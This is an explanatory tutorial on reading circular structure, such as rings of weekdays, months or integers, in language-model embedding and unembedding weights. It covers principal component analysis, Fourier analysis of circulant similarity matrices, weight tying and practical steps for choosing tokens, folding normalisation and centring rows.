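# Reading circular structure in language-model weights with principal component analysis of embeddings and unembeddings

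## Embeddings, unembeddings and principal components

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The network represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training, rather than by its spelling. Two matrices each hold one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The embedding matrix, W_E, contains the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. The network uses the vectors in the unembedding matrix, W_U, to compute how likely each token is to come next.

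The vectors for the months, the weekdays or the integers in a model's embedding or unembedding table sometimes fall on a circle, in calendar or numerical order, when plotted in two well-chosen dimensions. Researchers usually choose these dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). Three claims about such a plot are easy to confuse: that the circle is present in the weights, that it means more than smooth similarity between neighbouring tokens, and that the network computes with it. A plot can establish the first fairly quickly, but judging the other two requires understanding what the tables are for and what PCA does to them.

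### One token's way through the network

Suppose a transformer, the dominant design for language models, receives the text "The day after Monday is". Its embedding matrix W_E has V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and d columns, so each row is a vector of length d. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, gives typical ranges of 30,000 to 130,000 for V and 768 to 8,192 for d. To process the token "Monday", the network first copies that token's row from W_E. Some models, including GPT-2, then add a second learned vector that marks the token's position in the text.

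The result is the starting value of a running hidden vector for Monday's position, and every other position has its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the answer back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything that the layers have contributed so far. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer ℓ as

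h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, which is how "Monday" can influence the prediction at the last word, "is". The feed-forward part works on each position by itself.

After the last layer, the hidden vector h at that last position goes through a final normalisation, which fixes its overall size. In one common version, RMSNorm, whose formula appears in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), the normalised vector is

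z = γ ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε).

RMSNorm divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight from the vector γ. A tiny constant, ε, prevents division by zero. LayerNorm, used in many earlier models, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

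Then comes W_U, which also has one row per token (many papers write it the other way up, with one column per token). The score, or logit, of token t is the dot product of z with t's row w_t, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_t = exp(w_t · z) / Σ_s exp(w_s · z), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

A model's prediction depends only on differences between logits. For any two tokens, log(p_i / p_j) = (w_i − w_j) · z, so a component that all V rows share has no effect. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) removes this component first. Similarly, the component that the seven weekday rows share affects whether the next word is a weekday, while the differences among the rows, which are all that PCA keeps, affect which weekday it is.

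A token's row in W_E and its row in W_U thus serve different purposes, and the name "unembedding" is a little misleading. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. Its score for token t after token s is the dot product of t's unembedding with s's embedding, and at best the scores reflect how often t follows s in text. If W_U merely undid W_E, the model would predict that every word repeats itself, when it should, for example, give "Obama" a high score after "Barack".

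### Weight tying

Many models nevertheless use a single matrix for both purposes. Press and Wolf introduced this practice, weight tying, in 2017 for recurrent networks, where it reduced the number of parameters and improved predictions. According to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, GPT-2, BERT and Gemma tie their matrices, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not. Whether a model ties its matrices depends largely on its size, because tying saves a smaller share of the parameters in a large model. In Pythia, a family of open models with separate matrices, the two matrices hold 73.4% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter model but only 9.2% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Qwen3 models tie their matrices up to 4 billion parameters but not from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3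 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium models that still use tying. The small networks that researchers train on arithmetic can have tied or separate matrices. The network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which learned addition modulo 113, has separate matrices, with 113 number tokens and vectors of length 128.

A tied model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a plot of that matrix doesn't show which role shaped the structure in it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), for instance, reports an ordered circle of months in the unembedding weights of a two-layer transformer, but the model is tied, so these are also its embedding weights. Lopardo and colleagues have some evidence on which role shapes tied matrices more generally. They fitted a linear map from each matrix of an untied model, OLMo-1B, to the shared matrix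 of its tied counterpart, then compared each token's vectors by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). The average similarity was 0.719 for the untied unembedding and 0.525 for the untied embedding. When they trained a tied OLMo-1B from scratch, about 70% of the training signal reaching the shared matrix in the first thousand steps came from the output side.

The OLMo comparison is imperfect because the two models learned from different versions of a dataset and each was trained only once. But GPT-Neo and Pythia, which share their training data, show a gap in the same direction. A circle in a tied matrix is therefore probably best interpreted as a circle in an unembedding. In untied models, findings about one table may not hold for the other. In the untied OLMo-1B, the average cosine between a token's embedding and unembedding vectors was 0.012, and it rose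 only to 0.574 after the best linear map between the tables.

### Principal component analysis, step by step

The d coordinates of a row have no individual meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, and the model would behave as before. Plotting column 17 of W_E against column 403 would therefore show nothing in particular. PCA, which goes back to a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson, takes its axes from the vectors themselves:

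1. Choose n tokens and stack their rows into an n-by-d matrix X. For the weekdays, n = 7.
2. Compute the mean row μ and subtract it from every row. Call the result X_c.
3. Take the singular value decomposition, X_c = U S Qᵀ. The columns of U and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, of length n and d respectively, and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.
4. Keep the first few columns of Q, usually two. These directions, q₁ and q₂, are the leading principal components.
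5. Plot token i at the point ((x_i − μ) · q₁, (x_i − μ) · q₂). The decomposition already contains these numbers: they are σ₁U_i1 and σ₂U_i2.

Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, describes searching for the same directions one at a time. The first component is the direction along which the points spread most, the second is the direction of greatest spread among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that this is equivalent to finding the plane with the smallest total squared distance from the points. The explained variance of component k is its share of the total variance, σ_k² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

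The principal components depend heavily on which tokens are chosen in step 1. Elhage and colleagues ran PCA on entire embedding and unembedding tables and found that in wide models the vectors concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the dimensions. Seven rows among a hundred thousand hardly affect the leading directions of the whole table, so researchers looking for a circle of weekdays run PCA on the weekdays alone.

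In a small group of tokens, two principal components can explain much of the variance even if the tokens are unrelated. After centring, n vectors can spread over at most n − 1 dimensions, which is six for the weekdays. Seven perpendicular vectors of equal length spread evenly over all six, so any two components explain a third of the variance. Guha found that unrelated tokens are close to perpendicular in many models. A plane that explains 35% of the variance is therefore unremarkable for seven weekdays, though it would be striking for a thousand numbers.

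The same plot also comes out of a much smaller table. Let K = X_c X_cᵀ, the n-by-n Gram matrix of the centred vectors, whose entry K_ij is the dot product (x_i − μ) · (x_j − μ). Substituting the decomposition from step 3 gives

K = U S Qᵀ Q S Uᵀ = U S² Uᵀ,

because QᵀQ is the identity. The columns of U are therefore eigenvectors of K, with eigenvalues σ_k², and multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives exactly the coordinates of step 5. *Structure-Property Maps with Kernel Principal Covariates Regression* (2020) derives the same link. *Multidimensional Scaling, Sammon Mapping, and Isomap* (2020) states it as the equivalence of PCA with classical multidimensional scaling, a technique for drawing a map from a table of distances.

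The plot depends only on the pairwise dot products of the chosen vectors, so explaining those dot products is enough to explain the circle. Two models with vectors of length 768 and 8,192 produce the same plot if their seven-by-seven tables of dot products for the days of the week agree. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, so whether the week runs clockwise carries no information. When the two singular values are equal, the rotation of the plane is also arbitrary, so Monday's position on the circle carries no information either.

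### Circles, frequencies and periods

Number the weekdays j = 0 for Monday to j = 6 for Sunday. They have a circular representation if there are two perpendicular unit vectors a and b and a radius r such that, within the plane of a and b, each token's vector is close to

μ + r cos(2πj/7) a + r sin(2πj/7) b.

Each day then lies 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the day before. If the vectors have no other components, the centred dot product of days j and k is r² cos(2π(j − k)/7). This is 0.62r² for neighbouring days, −0.22r² for days two apart and −0.90r² for days three apart. Sunday and Monday are as similar as Monday and Tuesday. The matrix of these dot products is circulant because its entries depend only on the distance round the cycle, and circles follow algebraically from this kind of similarity. In this ideal case, PCA gives two equal singular values and the projected days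 form a regular heptagon. Real token vectors have many other components, so the first two principal components may not span the plane of the circle.

When the order of the tokens is known, the discrete Fourier transform (DFT) offers a more direct check. It rewrites the sequence of vectors x_0, …, x_(n−1) as a sum of waves. For each whole number f, compute two vectors of length d,

c_f = Σ_j x_j cos(2πfj/n) and s_f = Σ_j x_j sin(2πfj/n),

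and take the sum of their squared lengths as the power at f. The number f is the frequency, the number of turns round the circle in one pass through the sequence. The period, n/f, is the number of tokens per turn. At f = 0 the transform is just the sum of the vectors, which centring removes. The weekdays leave the frequencies 1, 2 and 3 (4 to 6 repeat them), and three pairs of waves exactly fill the six dimensions that PCA has to divide up.

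At frequency 1, the days of the week lie around the circle in calendar order. At frequency 2, the period is 3.5 days and the order becomes Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. This is still a circular representation, because a day's place in the week determines its angle. For the integers 0 to 99, frequency 10 gives a period of 10, so numbers with the same last digit share the same point.

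PCA does not use the order of the rows. Shuffling the rows of X, along with their labels, leaves every labeled point in the same place, so if the days of the week appear in sequence, that sequence comes from the vectors themselves. The DFT assumes an order and returns a number for each frequency, which is easier to compare and test than a PCA plot. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026), a study of multiplication in transformers, uses both methods. It plots W_E on its first three principal components and finds repeated curves, but it treats the plots as a qualitative check and bases its quantitative claims partly on measured Fourier power.

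### Weights and activations

The rows of W_E and W_U are weights, which are fixed after training, whereas the hidden vectors h_ℓ are activations, which the network computes afresh for each text. PCA also works on activations, but it requires choosing the texts, the layer and the position. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens through GPT-2 and recorded vectors at six points in every block. The choice of text can make the structure considerably harder to see. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined the ring that weekday activations form, using 16-token excerpts of web text that each end in a weekday. Activations for the same weekday scattered with a root-mean-square radius of 0.65 ring radii, while neighbouring weekdays were only 0.90 ring radii apart.

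In W_E, the token "Monday" has the same vector whatever the text. Much of the appeal of reading weights is that they are fixed, so anyone with the file can check the result without using a prompt. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, ran PCA on the embeddings of single-token numbers in ALBERT, a family of eight language models. The numerals from 0 to 20 and the corresponding words formed two elongated clusters, with values rising in the same direction along both. This structure is an approximate number line rather than a circle, and it appeared in models of every size.

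A weight plot shows what the model stores but not what the model does with it. Each layer multiplies the hidden vector by its own weights, and a layer whose weights are perpendicular to the plane of the circle gives the same output wherever on the circle a token lies. The model may therefore use the circle in W_E in one computation, several, or none. The circle also need not have formed for use in a computation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) obtains a circle of months from embeddings built from word co-occurrence statistics, which have no later layers to use it.

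W_U is closer to the model's output, since only the softmax follows it. Even so, the variance of a component is a poor guide to its importance. Shlens lists the idea that large variance marks the interesting structure as an assumption of PCA. Xu tested a related assumption in ten open models by changing the final hidden vector along the 5% of directions in which the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary vary least. The logits moved less than they did under random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much, because these directions carry a large share of the difference between the leading candidates for the next word. Xu's decomposition covers the full vocabulary, so it doesn't show that the minor components of seven weekday vectors matter to any prediction, but their low variance isn't evidence that they don't.

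## Why a circle appears as a pair of principal components

A PCA plot depends only on the dot products between the chosen vectors, which form the Gram matrix, so any circle in the plot must come from that matrix. If the dot product of two tokens' vectors depends only on the tokens' distance around a cycle, the principal components come in pairs with equal variance, and the tokens lie on a circle in the plane spanned by each pair.

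### From cyclic similarity to sines and cosines

Let G be the Gram matrix of the uncentred vectors of n tokens, numbered 0 to n − 1. Suppose G_ij = c(m), where m is the number of steps from i to j round the cycle. The direction of the steps doesn't matter, so c(m) = c(n − m). Each row of G is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, so G is a circulant matrix.

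Now choose a frequency f and write down the n numbers cos(2πfj/n), one for each token. Multiplying G by this list gives, in position i,

Σ_m c(m) cos(2πf(i + m)/n) = cos(2πfi/n) Σ_m c(m) cos(2πfm/n) − sin(2πfi/n) Σ_m c(m) sin(2πfm/n).

The last sum is zero, because c(m) equals c(n − m) while the sines that multiply them have opposite signs. What remains is the original list times a constant:

λ_f = Σ_m c(m) cos(2πfm/n).

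The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_f. The same steps work for the sine wave, sin(2πfj/n), and give the same eigenvalue.

The frequencies f = 0 and f = n/2 each have only one eigenvector, because the sine is 0 for every token. The cosine is 1 for every token at f = 0 and alternates between 1 and −1 at f = n/2, which exists only when n is even. The twelve months therefore have five pairs and two single eigenvectors.

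PCA centres the vectors first, which usually changes the eigenvectors of their Gram matrix. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, which proves this result for embeddings learned from co-occurrence statistics, explains why centring doesn't change them here. Every row of a circulant matrix has the same sum, so the constant list is already an eigenvector. Centring sets its eigenvalue to zero and leaves the other eigenvalues unchanged.

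To get the plot, scale each wave to unit length and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. A sine or cosine wave has squared length n/2, so token j lands at

√(2λ_f/n) · (cos(2πfj/n), sin(2πfj/n)).

This is a point on a circle of radius √(2λ_f/n), and each token lies f/n of a turn further round than the one before.

Circles also have a geometric explanation. Moving every token one place round the cycle leaves all the dot products unchanged, so some rigid motion of the space carries each token's vector to the next one's. This motion can only turn planes, flip lines or leave directions fixed. In a cycle of n tokens, n repetitions return every vector to its starting point, so the motion must turn each plane by a multiple of 1/n of a full circle. For the months, it turns the plane of frequency 1 by 30 degrees and the plane of frequency 2 by 60 degrees. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*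 (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text, uses this argument to show that the motion still carries each vector to the next when only the leading components are kept. This doesn't imply that any layer of a model performs the motion.

### A worked example with twelve months

Suppose each month has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each of its two neighbours and 0 with the other nine months. Vectors of twelve numbers can have these similarities if each month's vector has 1/√2 in its own position and the next month's, and zeros elsewhere. Neighbouring months then share one nonzero coordinate, and other pairs share none.

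The sum for λ_f has only three nonzero terms, which add up to 1 + cos(30f°). The eigenvalue at f = 0 is 2, and centring removes it. The remaining eigenvalues add up to 10.

| Frequency | Each eigenvalue | Share of variance in the plane | Radius | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.866 | 37.3% | 0.56 | Twelve points in calendar order |
| 2 | 1.5 | 30.0% | 0.50 | Six points, two months on each |
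| 3 | 1 | 20.0% | 0.41 | Four points, three months on each |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10.0% | 0.29 | Three points, four months on each |
| 5 | 0.134 | 2.7% | 0.15 | Twelve points in scrambled order |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | 0 | Nothing |

The first two principal components show a perfect circle but account for only 37.3% of the variance, and the next two account for almost as much. As a baseline, twelve unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length would have 18.2% of their variance in any two components, about half the circle's share. Explained variance doesn't measure roundness, so the low percentage is no reason to doubt that the circle is round.

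However, the plot distorts distances. January has a similarity of 0 with both March and July, so both are exactly √2 away from it in the full space, but on the plot March is 0.56 away and July is 1.12. The calendar order is real in the sense that it follows from which months are neighbours, and overlap between adjacent tokens can produce a perfect circle by itself.

Dropping components also changes the similarities. Keeping only the mean and the first two circles (five dimensions in total) changes the similarities between months one to six steps apart from 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 to 0.56, 0.20, −0.08, −0.11, 0.02, 0.11. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of oscillation, which they call ringing, when they reduced a 150-dimensional version of this construction to five dimensions. Oscillations in a table of similarities may therefore result from having too few dimensions rather than from any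 special relationship between, say, January and July.

How much of the variance the first circle holds depends on how quickly similarity falls with distance. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* found that an exponential decay fits the co-occurrence of months in Wikipedia well. If similarity shrinks by a factor q with each month of distance, and one also counts the longer routes that go round the year more than once, the eigenvalue λ_f is proportional to

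1 / (1 − 2q cos(2πf/n) + q²).

As q approaches 1, the first circle's share of the variance for twelve months rises towards an upper limit of 62.6%. Even very smooth similarity of this form therefore leaves more than a third of the variance outside that circle.

The fit fails for a month's co-occurrence with itself, but the effect is limited, because changing every diagonal entry of the Gram matrix by the same amount shifts all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. In the example, raising each month's similarity with itself from 1 to 2 enlarges the part of that month's vector that it shares with no other month. The circle stays perfect and its radius grows from 0.56 to 0.69, but its share of the variance falls to 27.3%.

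A perfect circle can exist in the vectors without appearing as a pair of principal components. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that random, untrained vectors almost certainly contain perfect circles of every frequency if they have at least as many coordinates as there are tokens. Each circle is visible when the vectors are projected onto the right two directions. A circle found by PCA counts as evidence because PCA chooses directions by variance, without using the order of the tokens.

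### Circles at other frequencies

At frequency 2, each month lies 60 degrees further around the circle than the last. January and July coincide, as do February and August, and so on, so the twelve months occupy six points. In general, n tokens at frequency f occupy n/gcd(f, n) points, where gcd(f, n) is the largest whole number that divides both f and n.

Frequency 5 has no common factor with 12 other than 1, so each month has its own position on the circle. The order round the circle is January, June, November, April, September, February, July, December, May, October, March, August. Neighbours are five months apart in the calendar because five steps of 150 degrees make two full turns plus 30 degrees. If we number the months from 0 to 11 and replace each number j with the remainder of 5j after division by 12, the new numbers run in order round the circle, as if the frequency were 1. January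 stays at 0, June moves from 5 to 1, and November moves from 10 to 2.

When the frequency f has no common factor with n, the calendar distance Δ between neighbours on the circle is the number for which fΔ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For months, the frequency and the distance both happen to be 5. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, also cover frequencies that share a factor with n, by dividing both f and n by gcd(f, n) before finding Δ. For the integers 0 to 99 at frequency 30, this gives frequency 3 on ten points, so Δ is 7 and the last digits run 0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3 around the circle.

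McCracken and colleagues use the relabelling to compare neurons of different frequencies in networks that add modulo n. They also compare the moduli 66 and 67 at frequency 11, which shows how much a common factor matters. With modulus 66, the numbers fall on only six points, and numbers that differ by 6 coincide. With modulus 67, every number has its own point, but numbers that differ by 6 are only 1/67 of a turn apart, so the eleven numbers that shared a point spread into a short arc.

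Frequencies above n/2 add no new circles because, as Ding and colleagues note, f and n − f describe the same circle traversed in opposite directions. For the 12 months, frequency 7 gives the mirror image of the circle at frequency 5.

Frequency 1 comes first in the example because neighbouring months are similar, but the derivation does not require this. Suppose each month has a similarity of 0.5 with the months three places away on either side, and 0 with all the others except itself. The eigenvalues are then 1 + cos(90f°), and the largest pair after centring belongs to frequency 4. The first two principal components hold 40% of the variance and show a triangle, with January, April, July and October at one corner. A network trained on arithmetic can likewise have several circles at high frequencies. In the embedding matrix of a network trained on modular addition, Ding and colleagues found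 ten principal components with significant singular values. They plotted these as five pairs, which formed rough circles, and the distances between neighbouring numbers on the circles matched the five strongest Fourier frequencies.

A third component often adds a second frequency. In the month example, the third component is a wave that rises and falls twice a year, so the circle bends into a saddle. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* shows this shape in three-dimensional plots of months. Plotting two components from different pairs gives a Lissajous curve instead of a circle, which can look like a figure of eight or a bent line. The same study found such curves in embeddings of all 365 calendar dates, made by treating phrases such as "January 1" as single words.

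### Why the rotation and reflection are arbitrary

The sine and cosine waves at one frequency have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector. For any angle φ, one can replace them with

cos φ · (cosine wave) + sin φ · (sine wave) and −sin φ · (cosine wave) + cos φ · (sine wave).

Shifting both waves by φ in the cycle keeps them perpendicular and explains the same variance, but turns every token on the plot by φ. When the eigenvalues are exactly equal, the pair of axes that PCA software returns depends on rounding errors and details of the algorithm. An eigenvector also remains an eigenvector when its sign is reversed, which reflects the plot.

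The radius, the angles between tokens and the tokens' order around the circle, up to reversal, are meaningful because they don't depend on the choice of axes within the plane. That choice can rotate or reflect the plot, so anyone comparing the circles of two models should first align one plot with the other.

In real weights, the two eigenvalues are almost never exactly equal, so the direction of the axes is determined by whatever breaks the symmetry, such as one month with an unusual vector. You still can't tell from the axes where the year begins. PCA keeps circles of different frequencies in separate planes as long as their eigenvalues differ, but it can mix two circles of the same size.

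### Uneven spacing and odd tokens

Vectors from real models have this symmetry only approximately. Park (2025), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, studied the same problem for physical systems such as grids of magnetic spins, where no site is special. Park averages the measured table over all shifts, which makes it exactly symmetric, and treats the difference from the original as a small disturbance. To a first approximation, the principal components are still Fourier waves. In the notation used here, each eigenvalue λ_f is close to 1/n times the Fourier power at f, with equality when the Gram matrix is exactly circulant.

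The disturbance must be small compared with the gaps between the eigenvalues of different frequencies. In the month example, the eigenvalues of the first two circles differ by 0.366, so a larger disturbance can mix their planes. Physicists can shrink the disturbance by collecting more samples, but a model has only twelve month vectors, and their irregularities are properties of the words.

Uneven spacing alone does little to obscure a circle. Suppose the months lie on a perfect circle in a single plane, and a researcher plots only January to September. The nine points still lie on that circle, at the same distances from one another, because PCA rotates the data without stretching them. However, the first component now explains 67% of the variance and the second only 33%. Unequal components are therefore weak evidence against a circle when the tokens leave a gap in it.

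When the vectors contain several frequencies, uneven spacing also mixes them, and there is no simple formula for the components. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* calculated them numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, using similarities that depended only on the distance between the states' centres. The leading components were no longer exact waves, but they still varied slowly across the map. Irregularities can also have causes other than spacing. The paper's plots of historical years have kinks at the two world wars, which it attributes to the large number of Wikipedia articles about those wars.

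A single odd token can distort the circle more. "May" is the obvious case among the months, because it is also a common verb. If May's vector in the worked example gains an extra component of length 1, perpendicular to all the other vectors, the change does not affect any wave that is zero at May, so one member of the first pair keeps its eigenvalue of 1.866. The other member, which peaks at May, mixes with other frequencies, and its eigenvalue rises to 2.25. On the plot, May lies 1.17 from the centre, about twice the original radius. The other eleven months form an oval 0.73 wide and 1.12 high, still in calendar order.

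If the extra component is much longer, the first principal component mainly separates May from the other months. The second is still the wave that is zero at May, so June coincides with October on it, and July with September. A plot of the first two components then looks like a line of months with one outlier. The ring appears in the second and third components instead, where the other eleven months form a loop with a gap between April and June.

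It is therefore reasonable to compute the components without May and then project May onto them, as *Symmetry in language statistics* does for its word embeddings. In the example, May then falls between April and June, a little inside the ring. Researchers should report this choice, since leaving out enough awkward tokens could make many plots look better.

Context can also remove the distortion, but only in activations. When the same researchers gave a language model each month on its own, May stayed out of place through all the layers. When they put "The month of the year is" before it, the distortion faded. A row of W_E or W_U has no context, so the row for "May" has to represent both the month and the verb.

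## Finding and plotting a circle in a weight matrix

Plotting a circle in W_E or W_U requires choosing which tokens to include, how to prepare their rows and which directions to plot. Bad choices can hide a real circle or make an accidental one look convincing. The following procedure requires only the model's weights and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

### Step 1: Choose the tokens

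Most tokenizers have several tokens for a common word. "Monday" with a leading space, "Monday" without one and "monday" can each have their own separately learned row. The form with a capital and a leading space is usually the best choice for English weekdays and months, because they mostly appear that way in running text. Mixing the forms is risky because if four of the days have a leading space and three don't, the difference between the two groups may take up the first principal component.

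Each word should also be a single token, since a word that the tokenizer splits has no row of its own. Gemma 2 2B, for example, splits numbers into digits, so it has no row for 12. Llama 3's tokenizer has a token for every integer from 0 to 999, and Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use all 1,000 to study number embeddings in *Convergent Evolution*. The number of tokens can also affect activations, even though the model has read the whole name by then. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, the first component of Gemma 2 2B's activations for US states mainly distinguished names with two tokens, such as New York, from the rest, so the researchers left that component out of their maps.

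Some month and weekday names have a second meaning that can distort their embeddings. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured this effect for the verb "may" in month embeddings built from co-occurrence counts. In their lower-case sample of Wikipedia, "may" occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months. When they kept only the 3,129 occurrences next to numbers or other months, the average cosine between the months' vectors and their predicted positions rose from 0.90 to 0.96. You can't filter a finished weight matrix this way, but the capital letter in "May" excludes most uses of the verb. Weekday abbreviations are a bigger problem, since "sun", "sat" and "wed" are all ordinary words.

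It is best to fix the list of tokens before looking at any plot. Making the list requires a guess about which tokens form a cycle. Researchers can search without that guess by clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many rarely active parts.

### Step 2: Prepare the rows

In W_U, start with γ, the learned weights of the final normalisation. If ĥ is the hidden vector after division by its root mean square but before multiplication by γ, the logit of token t is

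w_t · (γ ⊙ ĥ) = (γ ⊙ w_t) · ĥ.

Multiplying each column of W_U by its entry in γ therefore gives an equivalent matrix that applies directly to ĥ. This step, called folding, matters because the split between γ and W_U is arbitrary. Halving one entry of γ and doubling the matching column of W_U leaves every prediction unchanged, but it stretches a plot of the unfolded rows along that coordinate. In a tied model, folding applies only when the matrix is used as the unembedding, so the embedding and unembedding plots can differ even though both come from the same matrix.

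TransformerLens, a software library for examining transformers, folds the normalisation by default when it loads a model, according to the *further comments* page in its documentation. Two people who plot the same model with different software may therefore get different pictures. The page also describes a simplification for models with LayerNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each hidden vector, so the mean of each folded row's own coordinates has no effect on the logits and one can subtract it, which RMSNorm does not allow.

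Next comes the mean over tokens. Adding one vector v to every row of W_U changes every logit by the same amount, v · z, and the softmax cancels the change:

exp((w_t + v) · z) / Σ_s exp((w_s + v) · z) = exp(v · z) exp(w_t · z) / (exp(v · z) Σ_s exp(w_s · z)) = p_t.

Subtracting the mean of all V rows from each row doesn't change the model's predictions, so this mean carries no information about them. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) shows that the mean row only sets the average logit, which equals the dot product of the mean row with the hidden vector. The paper cites earlier work that attributes the rows' common shift away from the origin to Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

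Gemma 2 is an exception because it replaces each logit l with c tanh(l/c), where c is 30 by default, before applying the softmax. This compresses large logits more than small ones, so a common shift no longer cancels exactly. The argument also does not apply to W_E, because an added vector would pass through all the network's nonlinear layers.

For PCA, one should subtract the mean of the chosen rows, in both W_E and W_U. The seven weekday rows share whatever distinguishes weekdays from other words, so without centring, the first component would mostly point from the origin towards the group. Subtracting this mean also removes the vocabulary mean, which every row contains.

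Whether to scale the rows to unit length is a harder decision. Scaling prevents a few long rows from dominating the plot, but the lengths are part of the model, and scaling a row of W_U changes its logits. The scaled plot also depends on the mean of the vocabulary, which is otherwise irrelevant. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that for any two different rows of W_U, adding some vector to every row of the matrix makes their cosine similarity 1 or −1 without changing the model's probabilities. For example, the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) have a cosine of 0.8, but subtracting 0.75 from every coordinate turns them into (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which have a cosine of −1. Anyone who scales the rows of W_U should therefore subtract the mean of the whole vocabulary first, and preferably show the unscaled plot too.

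Even after centring, closeness in W_U doesn't measure which tokens are likely together. Nielsen gives five centred rows in which two have a cosine of 0.8 but can never tie for the highest probability, because a third row lies between them. Monday and Wednesday can't tie for the highest probability either on a regular circle of weekdays, considering that plane alone, because any hidden vector that favours them equally over Thursday through Sunday favours Tuesday even more.

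### Step 3: Run PCA and inspect several planes

The first step after running PCA on the prepared rows is to check the explained variances. A circle needs two components with similar variance, which are usually next to each other in the list. The next step is to plot every pair among the first five or six components.

The first two components are often the right ones to plot. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circles in the first two components of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B activations, at many layers, for prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". However, anything that varies more than the day of the week will push the circle into later components. *Spokes, not a Ring* ran Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The first component of the activations reflected the time, with 99% of its variance lying between hours.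 The ring of weekdays was in the second and third components, so a plot of the first two would have shown only one of its dimensions. In a weight matrix, the use of "May" as a verb or a difference between common and rare words can have the same effect.

Six components give fifteen pairs to plot, and a loose ring is more likely to appear by chance among fifteen plots than in one. Researchers should therefore say how many plots they examined. Some of the plots may show Lissajous curves, or an undulation like the one in the third component of the months in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

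Both axes need the same scale, because stretching one of them can turn an oval into a circle. The "whitening" option in PCA software should stay off for the same reason, since it gives every component the same variance. Straight lines between consecutive tokens show their order without suggesting, as a smooth closed curve would, that the points between Monday and Tuesday also mean something. *Spokes, not a Ring* tested this in activations and found that neighbouring weekdays were between 44 and 60 degrees apart on the ring, and that neither times of day nor natural text filled the gaps.

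### Step 4: Project onto one frequency

If the order of the tokens is known, the DFT can find a circle that PCA has missed or mixed with something else. Compute the vectors c_f and s_f for each frequency, as defined earlier. The share of the total power at frequency f is

P_f = 2(|c_f|² + |s_f|²) / (n Σ_j |x_j − μ|²),

without the factor of 2 when f = n/2. The shares for frequencies from 1 to n/2 add up to 1.

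For a long sequence such as the integers from 0 to 999, researchers usually plot power against frequency and look for spikes. Fu and colleagues divide the power at each frequency by the median over all frequencies, which puts models with long and short vectors on the same scale. They count a peak as a Fourier spike if it visibly stands out from neighbouring frequencies.

A spike indicates a circle only if c_f and s_f are also perpendicular and equally long. If the rows vary along a single direction, there can still be a spike, but c_f and s_f lie along the same line, and so do the tokens. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. This list can't contain a circle because it has only one value per number.

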